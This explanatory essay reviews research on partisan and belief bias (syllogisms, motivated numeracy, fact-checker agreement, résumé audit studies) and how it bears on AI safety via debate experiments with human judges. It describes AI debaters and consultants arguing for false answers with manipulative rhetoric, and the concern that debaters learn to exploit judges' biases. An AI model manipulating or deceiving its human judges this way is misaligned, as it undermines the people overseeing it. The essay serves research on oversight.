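Vladimíra Čavojová and her colleagues at the Slovak Academy of Sciences tested for bias on a single issue, abortion. They asked 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, most of them university students, for their views on abortion, then had them judge the validity of 36 syllogisms, some neutral and some with a conclusion that favoured one side of the debate. Jarrett (2018) reports in *"My-side bias" makes it difficult for us to see the logic* that participants had trouble accepting valid arguments against their own view and rejecting invalid arguments for it.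 The effect was statistically significant but modest, and seemed stronger among people with more pro-life attitudes.

Participants with some training in logic showed more of this bias. But *Ideología y razonamiento* (2020), a study of 247 people who judged arguments about abortion and the minimum age of criminal responsibility, found less bias among those with more training. Because these results conflict, experimenters cannot assume that a course in logic protects a judge from this bias.

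*Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) reports four experiments in which people's ideology affected their judgements of political syllogisms. Paying bonuses for correct answers did not reduce the effect, which counts against the idea that participants know the right answer but give the one that favours their side.

### The same table as skin cream and as gun control

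Arithmetic can also determine the right answer. Motivated numeracy is the hypothesis that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively, to protect the beliefs of their political or cultural group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* by showing people a table of four numbers. Some participants read that the table came from a trial of a skin cream for rashes. Others read that it came from a study of crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

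Here is a gun-control version with the numbers given in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 223 / 298 = 74.8% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 107 / 128 = 83.6% |

Participants did not see the last column. In these invented data, gun control reduced crime: crime rose in about three cities with gun control for every one where it fell, compared with about five for every one in cities without it. People reach the opposite conclusion if they compare 223, the largest number in the table, with either 107 or 75. The comparison with 107 is misleading because the study included more than twice as many cities with gun control as without it.

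Swapping the headings "Crime rose" and "Crime fell" reverses the correct answer without changing the arithmetic. Experimenters can therefore make one item that suits supporters of gun control and one that suits opponents, with the same numbers and the same tempting mistake. Few designs match the difficulty of congruent and incongruent items so closely. Participants only have to say what the table shows, so they can answer correctly even if they doubt that any such study is right.

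Participants who were good with numbers did better on the skin-cream table, but they did better on the gun-control table only when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues therefore found the widest political split among the people best able to do the calculation. They took this as evidence against the view that the public argues over risks because it understands too little science. The result would be alarming for anyone who oversees AI, because hiring more capable judges is the obvious remedy for bad verdicts, and it might widen the split.

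That part of the result has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one independent team that reproduced it, in Australia, six papers that failed to, and three with mixed results. They classed *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed. The original researchers replied that some of these attempts used small or unrepresentative samples, and the objection was reasonable in at least one case. An early failed replication, criticized in a guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's blog, tested 66 students, of whom about 1% were conservative, which is too few to measure a gap between the political camps.

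Stagnaro and colleagues tried to meet that objection with a preregistered study of 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original. Participants came from a panel designed to represent the American population, and one of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that it was representative enough. Each participant saw a table on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). But numerical ability improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not.

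On gun control, the original topic, the difference was in the opposite direction, though it was not statistically significant. Participants below the median in numerical ability were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them than when it did not, while those above it were only 2 points more accurate, a gap that could be due to chance. This is not enough evidence to claim that skill with numbers protects people from bias. The safer conclusion is that capable judges make fewer mistakes overall, but the mistakes they do make may still favour their own side.

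People who guess instead of doing the arithmetic may go with what they already believe, so Stagnaro and colleagues also asked participants about their prior beliefs. With those beliefs taken into account, political identity still made a difference of 8.1 points, and agreement with the prior belief added another 6.1.

The political gap appears in most of these studies but not all. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, cite a Swedish experiment in which 69.3% of participants were correct when the answer fitted their beliefs and 50.5% when it did not. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, by contrast, 1,114 Americans were given tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other aspects of the pandemic, and there was no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of them. On some topics, however, participants did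 much better when the table showed an increase than when it showed a decrease, or the reverse. An expectation shared by both parties could produce such errors. Comparing the parties would not reveal them, so experimenters should also check whether everyone does worse on one version of an item.

### Detective stories with a known culprit

In all these studies, people worked alone on a problem. Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories, described earlier, instead used debates about a question with a fixed answer, since each story's writer had decided who committed the crime. The innocent suspect was also a plausible choice, because Liu and colleagues picked the one whom readers of a mystery website had most often thought guilty.

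The researchers used AI to help write 17 debates for each of four stories, 68 in total. In every debate, each side presented some facts, made its accusation, and then gave a rebuttal. One debate per story was a plain version, and the other 16 each used one of four techniques: anchoring, jargon, logical fallacies or sheer length. For each story, the truthful side used each technique in two debates, and the false side used it in two others.

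This last feature matters most for anyone who wants to reuse the design. If only the false side had used manipulative rhetoric, a drop in accuracy might have meant that the rhetoric worked or just that the false side had argued better. Because the design tested the rhetoric on both the true side and the false side, the researchers could measure how far it shifted verdicts, whichever side was right. The average shift of 8.6 points means that a side with an even chance of winning would win about 59% of the time if it used one of the techniques and 41% if its opponent did.

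No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 points for length, with a confidence interval for length of −0.8 to 22.3. This is weak evidence that any particular technique has no effect, because the researchers had planned for only 80 judges per technique. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges who were swayed by them were not necessarily biased.

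The opponent had less chance to respond than in a real debate. To make a manipulated version, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal but left the other side's speeches as they were in the plain version. The opponent therefore never pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon, although exposing such tricks is an opponent's main purpose. The experiment shows that judges are vulnerable to the rhetoric, but not how much of the effect would remain if the opponent could respond to it.

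The effect may also be larger than usual because the researchers kept only rhetoric that had already swayed an AI model. This is reasonable for a study of vulnerability, since training would also select for arguments that win, but it doesn't show how often ordinary AI debaters would mislead people. Screening with AI judges would be riskier for charged subjects because language models also show belief bias, so they might select items that exploit their own leanings and miss those that would sway people.

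Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each mystery had a fixed speaking order, and the truthful side opened in two of the four. Liu and colleagues treat the gap as an effect of speaking order, but it could have arisen because those two mysteries were easier. Anyone repeating the experiment should use more than four mysteries and run each one in both speaking orders.

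The study left out confirmation bias because it is hard to create by changing the text alone. The four remaining weaknesses are all cognitive, so an experimenter studying ethical bias would have to change the design.

### Adding an ethical bias to the design

The simplest change would be to vary a suspect's group. Suppose a story has two suspects, Daniel and Yusuf. In one version Yusuf is guilty, and in the other the experimenters swap the names and change nothing else. Half the judges read each version. Each name belongs to the culprit equally often, and the experimenters can tell the judges this, so a suspect's apparent religion is no evidence of guilt.

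The invented figures below are for two groups of judges, one that scored as hostile to Muslims on an earlier questionnaire and one that scored as neutral.

| Judges | Correct when Yusuf is guilty | Correct when Daniel is guilty | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile camp | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Neutral camp | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Overall accuracy is the same in both camps, but the hostile judges accuse Yusuf 70% of the time when he is guilty and 50% of the time when he is innocent, while the neutral judges accuse him 60% and 40% of the time. The hostile judges are therefore 10 percentage points more likely to accuse him in either case, a difference comparable to the effect of the rhetoric in Liu and colleagues' study.

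A second stage could test whether debaters make this worse. In some debates, one side would hint that Yusuf's community protects its own, and the opponent would be free to object. The experimenters would assign this tactic to the truthful and the false side equally often. Other judges would read the facts without any debate. If the hostile camp's lean were 10 points without a debate and 4 points after one, debate would have reduced the bias. If the lean rose to 18 points when a debater could exploit it, debate would have made the bias worse, as Irving and Askell feared. The experiment would have to be large, because it would need enough judges in each camp under each condition, and eighty judges per technique were too few to establish effects of 7 to 11 points.

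Syllogisms can also be part of a debate. In *Belief vs. Logic*, 404 participants read about two people discussing racism and then judged the validity of 12 syllogisms. Before judging, they saw a profile that made one of the speakers seem more or less of an authority. An AI debate could include syllogisms as steps in a longer case. Judges would give a verdict on the whole debate and also say whether particular steps follow, and only their answers about the steps would need a key. Experimenters could then use topics on which the overall verdict is disputed, though they would learn only how well judges assess the steps.

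### From puzzles to real disputes

A judge who does well on logic puzzles may still do badly on real disputes. In *Logical ability and motivational mechanisms in argument evaluation*, 138 people evaluated both formal arguments, which logic can settle, and informal ones. Their bias towards their own side was markedly stronger on the informal arguments. The syllogism task requires people to assume that the premises are true, but in most political arguments the disagreement is about whether they are. Someone can follow that instruction perfectly and still dismiss every unwelcome study about prisons when the instruction is absent. A low score is just as hard to generalize from, because people who are near chance on abstract logic may still manage familiar arguments about their own town.

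Puzzles also tend to have short proofs, and one of Irving and Askell's nine requirements was that a complete proof should not fit into the debate. The gun-control table falls far short of this requirement, because an honest debater only has to write that crime rose in 74.8% of the cities with gun control and 83.6% of those without, and the judge can check the division. Gustafsson and colleagues came close to testing whether this would work. They gave people in Britain a similar table, on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism, and then showed it to them again with some help. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the political bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. If the same thing happened in a debate, the improvement would come from the percentages, which one honest adviser could have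 supplied without an opponent.

Experimenters could use a proof too long for the debaters to discuss in full. For example, the answer might depend on forty tables when the debaters have room to discuss only three. The false side would have to hide its error in one of the forty, the truthful side would have to find it, and the judge would have to check only the disputed step. The correct answer would still be certain, but the truthful side would have a harder task than with a short proof. The design would also show whether judges check a step less carefully when they like the conclusion it supports.

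Detective stories avoid the problem in another way, because their evidence can be interpreted differently and no calculation settles the answer. But the author then decides which answer is correct. The false suspect in Liu and colleagues' stories was someone many readers had also suspected, and their judges' accuracy, averaged across the two speaking orders, was about 52%, barely above chance. Some of those judges may have weighed the evidence sensibly and still disagreed with the author, so a wrong verdict on a story is weaker evidence of a mistake than a wrong answer about the table.

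## Disputed factual claims checked by experts

Experimenters can test judges on political arguments about the real world by using claims that the public disputes but that documents or expert research have settled. For example, many people have strong feelings about masks, but researchers can measure how many droplets get through homemade cloth masks and surgical masks. The answer key is less certain than a puzzle's, however, because experimenters have to rely on someone else's reading of the evidence.

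### Debates about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with opposed views of the pandemic to judge AI debates about 121 claims. They took the claims from *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 1,504 claims made to test fact-checking software. Wang and colleagues searched news sites such as the BBC and *The New York Times* for passages that cited a scientific paper on the coronavirus. Eight graduate students, half of them in the life sciences, took a claim from each passage and wrote a second claim that contradicted it. In one pair, one claim was that cloth masks protect people much less than medical masks, and the other was that they protect people just as well. The students also marked the sentences in the cited paper's abstract that supported one claim and refuted the other.

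Many of these claims would have made poor debates, so Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, check them against six criteria, mostly drawn from Irving and Askell's nine requirements. The false answer had to be plausible, and people's existing beliefs had to be capable of affecting their first answer. The claim also had to be realistic, free of telltale wording, unlikely to go out of date, and specific enough for reliable sources to settle. The researchers then reviewed the remaining claims by hand and kept 121. One claim is that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19. Others are that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms, and that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure.

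The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views. The other half were sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. In each session, a judge read a claim, called it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then questioned one or two AI advisers over three rounds and answered again. GPT-4o played every adviser. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, a consultant had a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. The advisers could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false answer, but the judges could not read the scientific papers.

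The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the latter was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

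Both camps improved by about 7 points over the course of a debate, so these figures don't show that debate suits people with mainstream views better. The camps differed in how they responded to consultancy, which made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. They corrected a wrong answer in about 15.5% of sessions under either method, so the second adviser helped them almost entirely by stopping the first from talking them out of a correct answer.

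Sceptics were harder to mislead than mainstream judges. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, 60.5% of mainstream judges gave it up, but only 39.1% of sceptics did. When a consultant supported a judge's wrong answer, sceptics still switched to the correct one in 27.7% of sessions, and mainstream judges in 9.3%. People who distrust official accounts of the pandemic may also distrust an AI adviser, which would help them whenever the adviser was wrong. But each of these percentages comes from only 43 to 76 sessions, so this explanation is tentative.

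Debate also gave judges a more accurate sense of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence was only slightly informative even after a debate.

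The comparison between the two methods is imperfect because the debate judges were more practised and probably more diligent. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 were about as accurate before the debates as the full group had been before consultancy, so they do not seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at following an argument. Assigning judges to the two methods at random would have avoided this problem. Some of the 7-point improvement might also have come from thinking about a claim for another ten minutes. The experimenters could have tested this by giving other judges the same time without an adviser.

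Rahman and colleagues tested whether the results held for another subject by giving AI judges 184 claims about the climate. Truthful consultants made these judges more accurate and untruthful ones made them much less accurate, while their accuracy was steadier after debates. This suggests that the danger of relying on one adviser extends beyond COVID-19. But because no people took part, the test could not show whether views about climate change distort human verdicts. Also, about 80% of the claims were true, so a judge who called every claim true would have done well without understanding any of them.

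### Did the judges' leanings cause their mistakes?

Before the debates, the mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and the sceptics 62.0%, so knowing a judge's camp would barely have helped predict whether the judge would be wrong. This is surprising, because the researchers had selected the sceptics for rejecting the scientific consensus.

One explanation is that the judges' leanings had little to do with most of the claims. For example, neither camp has an obvious reason to want men to have more antibodies than women. The researchers used GPT-4o to match claims to the survey questions that judges answered, but a claim can be about a subject a judge cares about without favouring that judge's side.

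Another explanation is that both camps were biased in opposite directions. A judge who strongly supports masks might reject the claim that homemade ones work less well than surgical ones, while a sceptic might accept it readily. The sceptic would be more likely to err on other claims, so the camps' total scores could still be equal, as they were for the two invented camps with congruence gaps of 34 points.

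The congruence gap would distinguish between these explanations, but Rahman and colleagues do not report it. They compared sessions in which the consultant supported the judge's first answer with those in which the consultant opposed it. That comparison concerns how judges respond to disagreement, and a judge's first answer may be a guess unrelated to politics. Judges who started a debate with a wrong answer corrected it 33.3% of the time if they were at least 70% confident, and 61.5% of the time if they were less than 40% confident. This difference might reflect stubbornness, but under Bayes' rule a more confident person should also need more evidence to change sides.

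To calculate the gap, researchers would have to record which camp each correct answer suits. They could show the claims, without the answers, to other people from both camps and ask which answer someone with their views would prefer. If the two groups reliably gave opposite replies, the claim would be congruent for the camp that preferred the correct answer and incongruent for the other. Researchers could use claims on which neither group had a preference to measure how accurate each camp was when its leaning was not involved.

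The experiment also did not test the danger that most concerned Irving and Askell, that debaters would learn to play to a judge's bias. The advisers in the human study knew nothing about the judges, and only AI judges given human personas faced advisers who could tailor their arguments. Two language models that analysed the transcripts found that debaters relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely appealed to emotion. The results are therefore encouraging about evidence-based debate between people with opposed views of the pandemic, but they provide little evidence of how those views affected the verdicts.

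### What the label "true" means

All the accuracy figures also depend on the labels in Check-COVID. Each label records only whether one scientific abstract supports or refutes a claim. That abstract may describe a single study that later research contradicted, or leave out limitations stated in the full paper.

Writing contradictory claims also risks mislabelling, because both claims can be false. If a study finds that cloth masks protect people slightly less than medical masks, then it is false that cloth masks protect people much less, and also false that they protect people just as well. A student who labelled one of these claims true because the other was false would be wrong. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by checking each claim against the evidence separately.

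Other students reviewed the claims, and Wang and colleagues proofread every one. They did not calculate how often annotators agreed, because each annotator had written different claims. But they could have given the claims and abstracts, without the labels, to a second group and counted how often it reached the same answers. Reviewers who can see a proposed answer are more likely to agree with it than people who have to work out the answer themselves.

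### How often fact-checkers agree

Experimenters who want more political claims can take labels from professional fact-checkers, most of them journalists, who investigate public statements and rate how true they are. Several studies have compared two organisations' ratings of the same statement to see how reliable these labels are.

Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared how PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker had rated statements by candidates before the 2016 US election. In a preliminary version of her paper, she claimed that 14 of about 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, pointed out that in none of these cases had one organisation called a statement true and the other called it false. Lim had converted each scale into two categories, so similar ratings near the middle could count as opposites.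 For example, PolitiFact's "Mostly False" and the *Post*'s "Two Pinocchios" fell into different categories.

Lim's conclusion was milder by the time she published the paper in 2018. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that she found the two organisations agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but agreed less often on statements in between.

Lee and colleagues made a larger comparison, using more than 22,000 articles that PolitiFact and Snopes had published between 2016 and 2022. Their software identified 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The ratings were identical for 521 of these (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why they differed:

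| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| The organisations used different rating categories | 98 |
| They focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes had too little evidence to decide, but PolitiFact reached a verdict | 13 |
| The organisations reached conflicting conclusions | 1 |

The one real conflict between Snopes and PolitiFact concerned a newspaper column by the politician Ben Carson, which said that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes assumed he meant immigrants, while PolitiFact thought he could have meant any American.

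One conflict in 749 is impressive, but it probably overstates how reliable the labels are. Lee and colleagues looked closely only at the pairs with different ratings. If the software wrongly matched 57 of those, it may also have wrongly matched some of the pairs that appeared to agree. The study also covers only the claims that both organisations chose to check, about 6% of Snopes's claims, and these may have been easier to settle than the rest.

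*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* rated statements that Donald Trump made during his first term as president. The two fact-checkers agreed moderately on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on whether it was deceptive at all. But the *Post*'s database listed only statements that the *Post* considered false or misleading, so the two could disagree on whether a statement was deceptive only if the *Post* had listed one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true.

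These studies support building an answer key only from claims that fact-checkers rate as plainly true or false. Fernández-Roldán and Teira (2024), in *The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking*, compared the rating scales of PolitiFact, Newtral in Spain and Pagella Politica in Italy, and found that they corresponded only at "True" and "False". The organisations' published guidelines also give fact-checkers a lot of freedom in choosing among the intermediate ratings. An experimenter who turned "Half True" into "True" would be marking judges wrong for disagreeing with a fact-checker's discretionary choice.

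### Agreement is not the same as accuracy

Even perfect agreement would not prove the labels correct. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) accused fact-checkers of treating facts as unambiguous when people can reasonably interpret them differently. They also objected to giving a single rating to a statement that makes several factual claims, and to rating predictions before anyone can know whether they will come true.

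Michelle Amazeen argued in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had overgeneralised and had no figures to support some of their criticisms. Her study of political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US elections found that fact-checkers were highly consistent. However, it treated every degree of inaccuracy the same, so it could not show whether fact-checkers agreed on how wrong a statement was. Uscinski replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that fact-checkers might agree because they shared a political bias, and that Amazeen could not infer accuracy from agreement.

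Uscinski is right that we can't infer accuracy from agreement. Suppose two fact-checkers each get 10% of true-or-false claims wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will both label 81% of claims correctly and 1% incorrectly, so they will agree on 82% of claims, and about 1.2% of the labels they agree on will be wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every claim, but 10% of those labels will be wrong, so their answer key will be less accurate even though they agree more often.

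Real fact-checkers probably fall between these extremes. They read each other's work. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it false, citing Snopes's article. This is sensible journalism, but it means that a second rating is not a fully independent check. It is not evidence of a shared political bias, however. When Markowitz and colleagues extended their comparison to Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, they found no pattern suggesting that ideology influenced the fact-checkers. This makes it less likely that fact-checkers treat the two parties differently, but it doesn't rule out assumptions that they all share.

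The complaint about statements with several parts is easier to address, because an experimenter can make each part a separate item. If the judges then disagree, it will be clear which part they disagree about. Fernández-Roldán and Teira describe how Newtral gave a single rating, "Misleading", to a claim that two parties had voted in the European Parliament against a liberal proposal to recognise Juan Guaidó as president of Venezuela, although its analysis dealt separately with whether the liberals had registered such a proposal and which parties had voted against it.

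Causal claims are harder to repair. Uscinski argued that Amazeen had ignored how contestable they are when they concern politics, society or the economy. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier comparison that supports this concern, in which fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt. The claim that longer prison sentences reduce reoffending is also causal. Official records can show how many people reoffended after serving ten years, but not how many of them would have reoffended after serving five. Experimenters would need strong studies that specialists with different politics accept before they could put this claim in an answer key.

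### Evidence that arrives later, and claims that never qualify

A claim's label can also become wrong as new evidence arrives. IVN's *How reliable are fact check sources* gives the example of Barack Obama's promise that people who liked their health care plan could keep it. PolitiFact rated this true in 2008 and named it the Lie of the Year in 2013. The promise was a prediction about a future law, so in 2008 a fact-checker could only have judged whether it matched the proposal. An experimenter using the 2008 label would have marked a judge wrong for doubting a promise that later failed.

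Experimenters can reduce this risk by writing the date or the source into the claim. One of the COVID-19 claims was that the drug molnupiravir gave promising results in early studies in cells and animals. Later trials in people could not make that false, because it concerns only what the early studies found. A claim that molnupiravir works well in people would have been more interesting to debate, but later trials could have overturned it. Rahman and colleagues tried to exclude claims that could go out of date, which protected their answer key but removed many of the disputes people had at the time.

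An answer key limited to claims that experts have settled will contain questions with unusually clear evidence. A judge can accept an unwelcome fact when three large trials support it but dismiss an equally unwelcome conclusion when the studies are mixed. If judges' leanings matter most when the evidence is weak, the experiment will underestimate how much they distort verdicts in disputes that experts haven't resolved. The experiment could also overestimate this distortion, because some settled claims are political symbols, and people may hold to their side's answer on those more stubbornly than they would on an unfamiliar question.

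Experimenters could test for this effect by asking specialists how certain they are about each claim, then checking whether the congruence gap grows as the specialists' certainty falls. The experimenters would still have no data on claims without a reliable label, so they would have to assume that the trend extends to those claims.

### How a faulty key can reverse a result

Mistakes in the answer key do the most damage when they favour one camp. Suppose camps A and B judge the same claims. On 90% of the claims, the key is right and both camps answer correctly 80% of the time. On the other 10%, the key is wrong. Camp A, which shares the leaning of the people who compiled the key, gives the key's answer on 60% of these claims, while camp B gives it on 20%. Each claim is either true or false, so a judge who rejects the key's wrong answer is right.

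| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Points from claims with a correct label | 72 | 72 |
| Points from the other claims, according to the key | 6 | 2 |
| Measured accuracy | 78% | 74% |
| Points from the other claims, according to the truth | 4 | 8 |
| True accuracy | 76% | 80% |

Camp B is 4 points more accurate than camp A, but the experimenters will report the reverse. They might conclude that camp B's politics make it resist the facts, even though B is right more often on the claims where the camps differ.

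More generally, let e be the share of claims with a wrong label, and let kA and kB be how often each camp gives the keyed answer on those claims. The key then changes camp A's lead over camp B by:

measured lead − true lead = 2e(kA − kB)

In the example, this is 2 × 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.20), or 8 points. Mistakes in the key change the lead only when one camp is more likely to share them, although mistakes that both camps are equally likely to share can still make both camps' measured accuracy too high or too low.

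A few such mistakes can produce a small difference between the camps. Before the debates in the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges led sceptics by 2.2 points. If three or four of the 121 claims were labelled wrongly, and mainstream judges chose the wrong label 40 points more often than sceptics on those claims, the errors could account for the whole lead. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is another reason not to draw conclusions about either camp from so small a difference.

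A faulty answer key also distorts the measurement of debate. If a claim has the wrong label, the experimenters will assign the false answer to the debater they consider truthful. If the other debater then persuades the judge with good evidence, the experimenters will record that deception succeeded. Debate's measured results on these claims will therefore get worse as debate works better. The wrong label also distorts the congruence gap, because an item that the experimenters count as congruent for camp A will actually be incongruent for it.

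### Building a key that both camps can trust

One safeguard is to use sources that both camps accept. Before the experiment, members of each camp could name the sources they would trust to settle a claim, without knowing what answer those sources give. Supporters and opponents of long prison sentences might reject each other's think tanks but accept the same official count of how many former prisoners had new convictions within two years. Choosing the source in advance makes it harder for people to reject it later just because they dislike the answer. But this safeguard tends to limit the experiment to narrow questions about records and counts, and it might leave few questions about COVID-19, since the sceptics in the study doubted much of what health authorities had told them.

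Experimenters should also have people try to find errors in the answer key. For each claim, they could ask one qualified reviewer from each camp to answer independently, then pay both for any convincing evidence that the proposed label is wrong. A third person would rule on the objections without knowing how the judges had voted. This would catch problems that friendly reviewers might miss, such as a claim with two possible meanings. It would not catch mistakes that both camps make, but those would be less likely to change which camp appears more accurate.

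The experiment needs equal numbers of claims that suit each camp, and these should be about equally difficult. This is harder with real facts than with the gun-control table, where experimenters could reverse the result by swapping two headings. Writing the opposite of a claim, as Wang and colleagues did, changes whether the correct response is "true" or "false" but leaves the underlying fact the same. If cloth masks protect people less, that fact suits the same camp however the claim is worded. Opposite wordings help detect judges who tend to answer "true" to everything, but experimenters have to find different facts to balance the politics.

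That search can introduce its own bias. If most well-documented falsehoods on a subject please one camp, experimenters may have to include obscure or doubtful claims to find enough that please the other. Using fewer claims or combining several subjects would be better than filling half the set with claims whose true-or-false labels are poorly supported. Ordinary claims that suit neither camp can show whether one group of judges is simply better informed.

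Finally, experimenters should publish the results with and without the claims that reviewers disputed. In the example of camps A and B, suppose the reviewers disputed exactly the 10% of claims with wrong labels. Without those claims, both camps would score 80%, so camp A would no longer appear to lead. The experimenters could also reverse the disputed labels, which would put camp B ahead by 4 points. If the leading camp depends on how they treat the disputed labels, they can't conclude from the experiment which camp is more accurate. They must decide how to identify disputed claims before anyone sees the verdicts, because otherwise they could drop claims to get the result they prefer.

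## Judgements that should not change when an irrelevant detail changes

Experimenters can look for bias without a full answer key if they know one thing the answer should not depend on. Nobody can say for certain whether a company ought to interview a particular applicant for a sales job, but most people agree that the answer should be the same whether the name on the application is Emily or Lakisha. An experimenter can show the application to many people, choose at random which name each person sees, and compare how often the two groups approve it. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the name made the difference, and some of the verdicts must be wrong.

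In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell pointed out that such an experiment works with only a partial source of truth. Experimenters don't need fact-checkers or scientific abstracts, so nobody can skew the result by mislabelling an answer. But with a job application they can measure only bias, whereas in the detective story with Daniel and Yusuf they would know who was guilty and could measure accuracy too.

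### One résumé, two names

Irving and Askell took their example from a well-known field experiment. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They adapted real résumés from job-search websites and sorted them into stronger and weaker ones before assigning names. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and each pair included one distinctively white name and one distinctively African American name.

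To choose names, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth records for first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African American in the records but did not strike many people that way. Any experiment of this kind needs a similar check, because a detail cannot sway judges who do not notice it.

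Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African American names. That 3.2-percentage-point gap equalled the benefit of about eight more years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for white names but by only 0.5 points for African American names, an increase that could be due to chance. Employers therefore seem to have given less weight to the rest of the evidence when the name was African American, rather than only subtracting a fixed penalty for the name. The judge in the earlier example makes a similar error by giving unwelcome evidence too low a likelihood ratio.

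The experiment is much weaker evidence about any single employer. For about 8.4% of the advertisements, employers treated the white applicants better, and for 3.5% they treated the African American ones better. The four résumés also differed in work history, so an employer who called only Emily may have preferred her previous job. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so these differences average out over 5,000 résumés but not over four.

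### What an average conceals

To learn about individual employers, researchers have to test each one many times. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters did this with 108 very large companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent up to eight applications for each job. They sent 83,643 applications in total. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

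The gap of about 2 percentage points is not much smaller than Bertrand and Mullainathan's, but the relative gap is far smaller (9% instead of 50%) because these companies contacted a much larger share of applicants. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly flag about one of the 23.

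In their results for sex, employers contacted men and women equally often on average. But some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the typical company's gap was 2.7 points from the average of zero. The average alone would have shown no sex discrimination. Opposite biases in a group of debate judges could cancel out in the same way. Identifying individual biased judges would be much harder, since a company in this study received up to 1,000 applications and few people would assess that many.

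Parents' income and education differ from one name to another, so employers might react to social class instead of race. Kline and colleagues tested this by comparing first names within the same race and sex, and could not rule out that all of them did equally well. This suggests that employers were responding mainly to the race and sex that the names conveyed. Another precaution worth copying was to mention a high school club for LGBTQ students on some résumés and an academic or political club on others, so that the researchers could separate a reaction to sexual orientation from a reaction to clubs in general.

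### Turning the test into a debate

In the original experiment, employers decided only whether to call an applicant back. Irving and Askell suggested letting two debaters exchange a few arguments before the judge decides. They thought that an argument against a candidate based on her name, or on inferences from it, could sound so plainly racist that at least some judges would stop discriminating. But a cleverer debater might avoid mentioning the name and instead question whether she would "fit in" with the customers.

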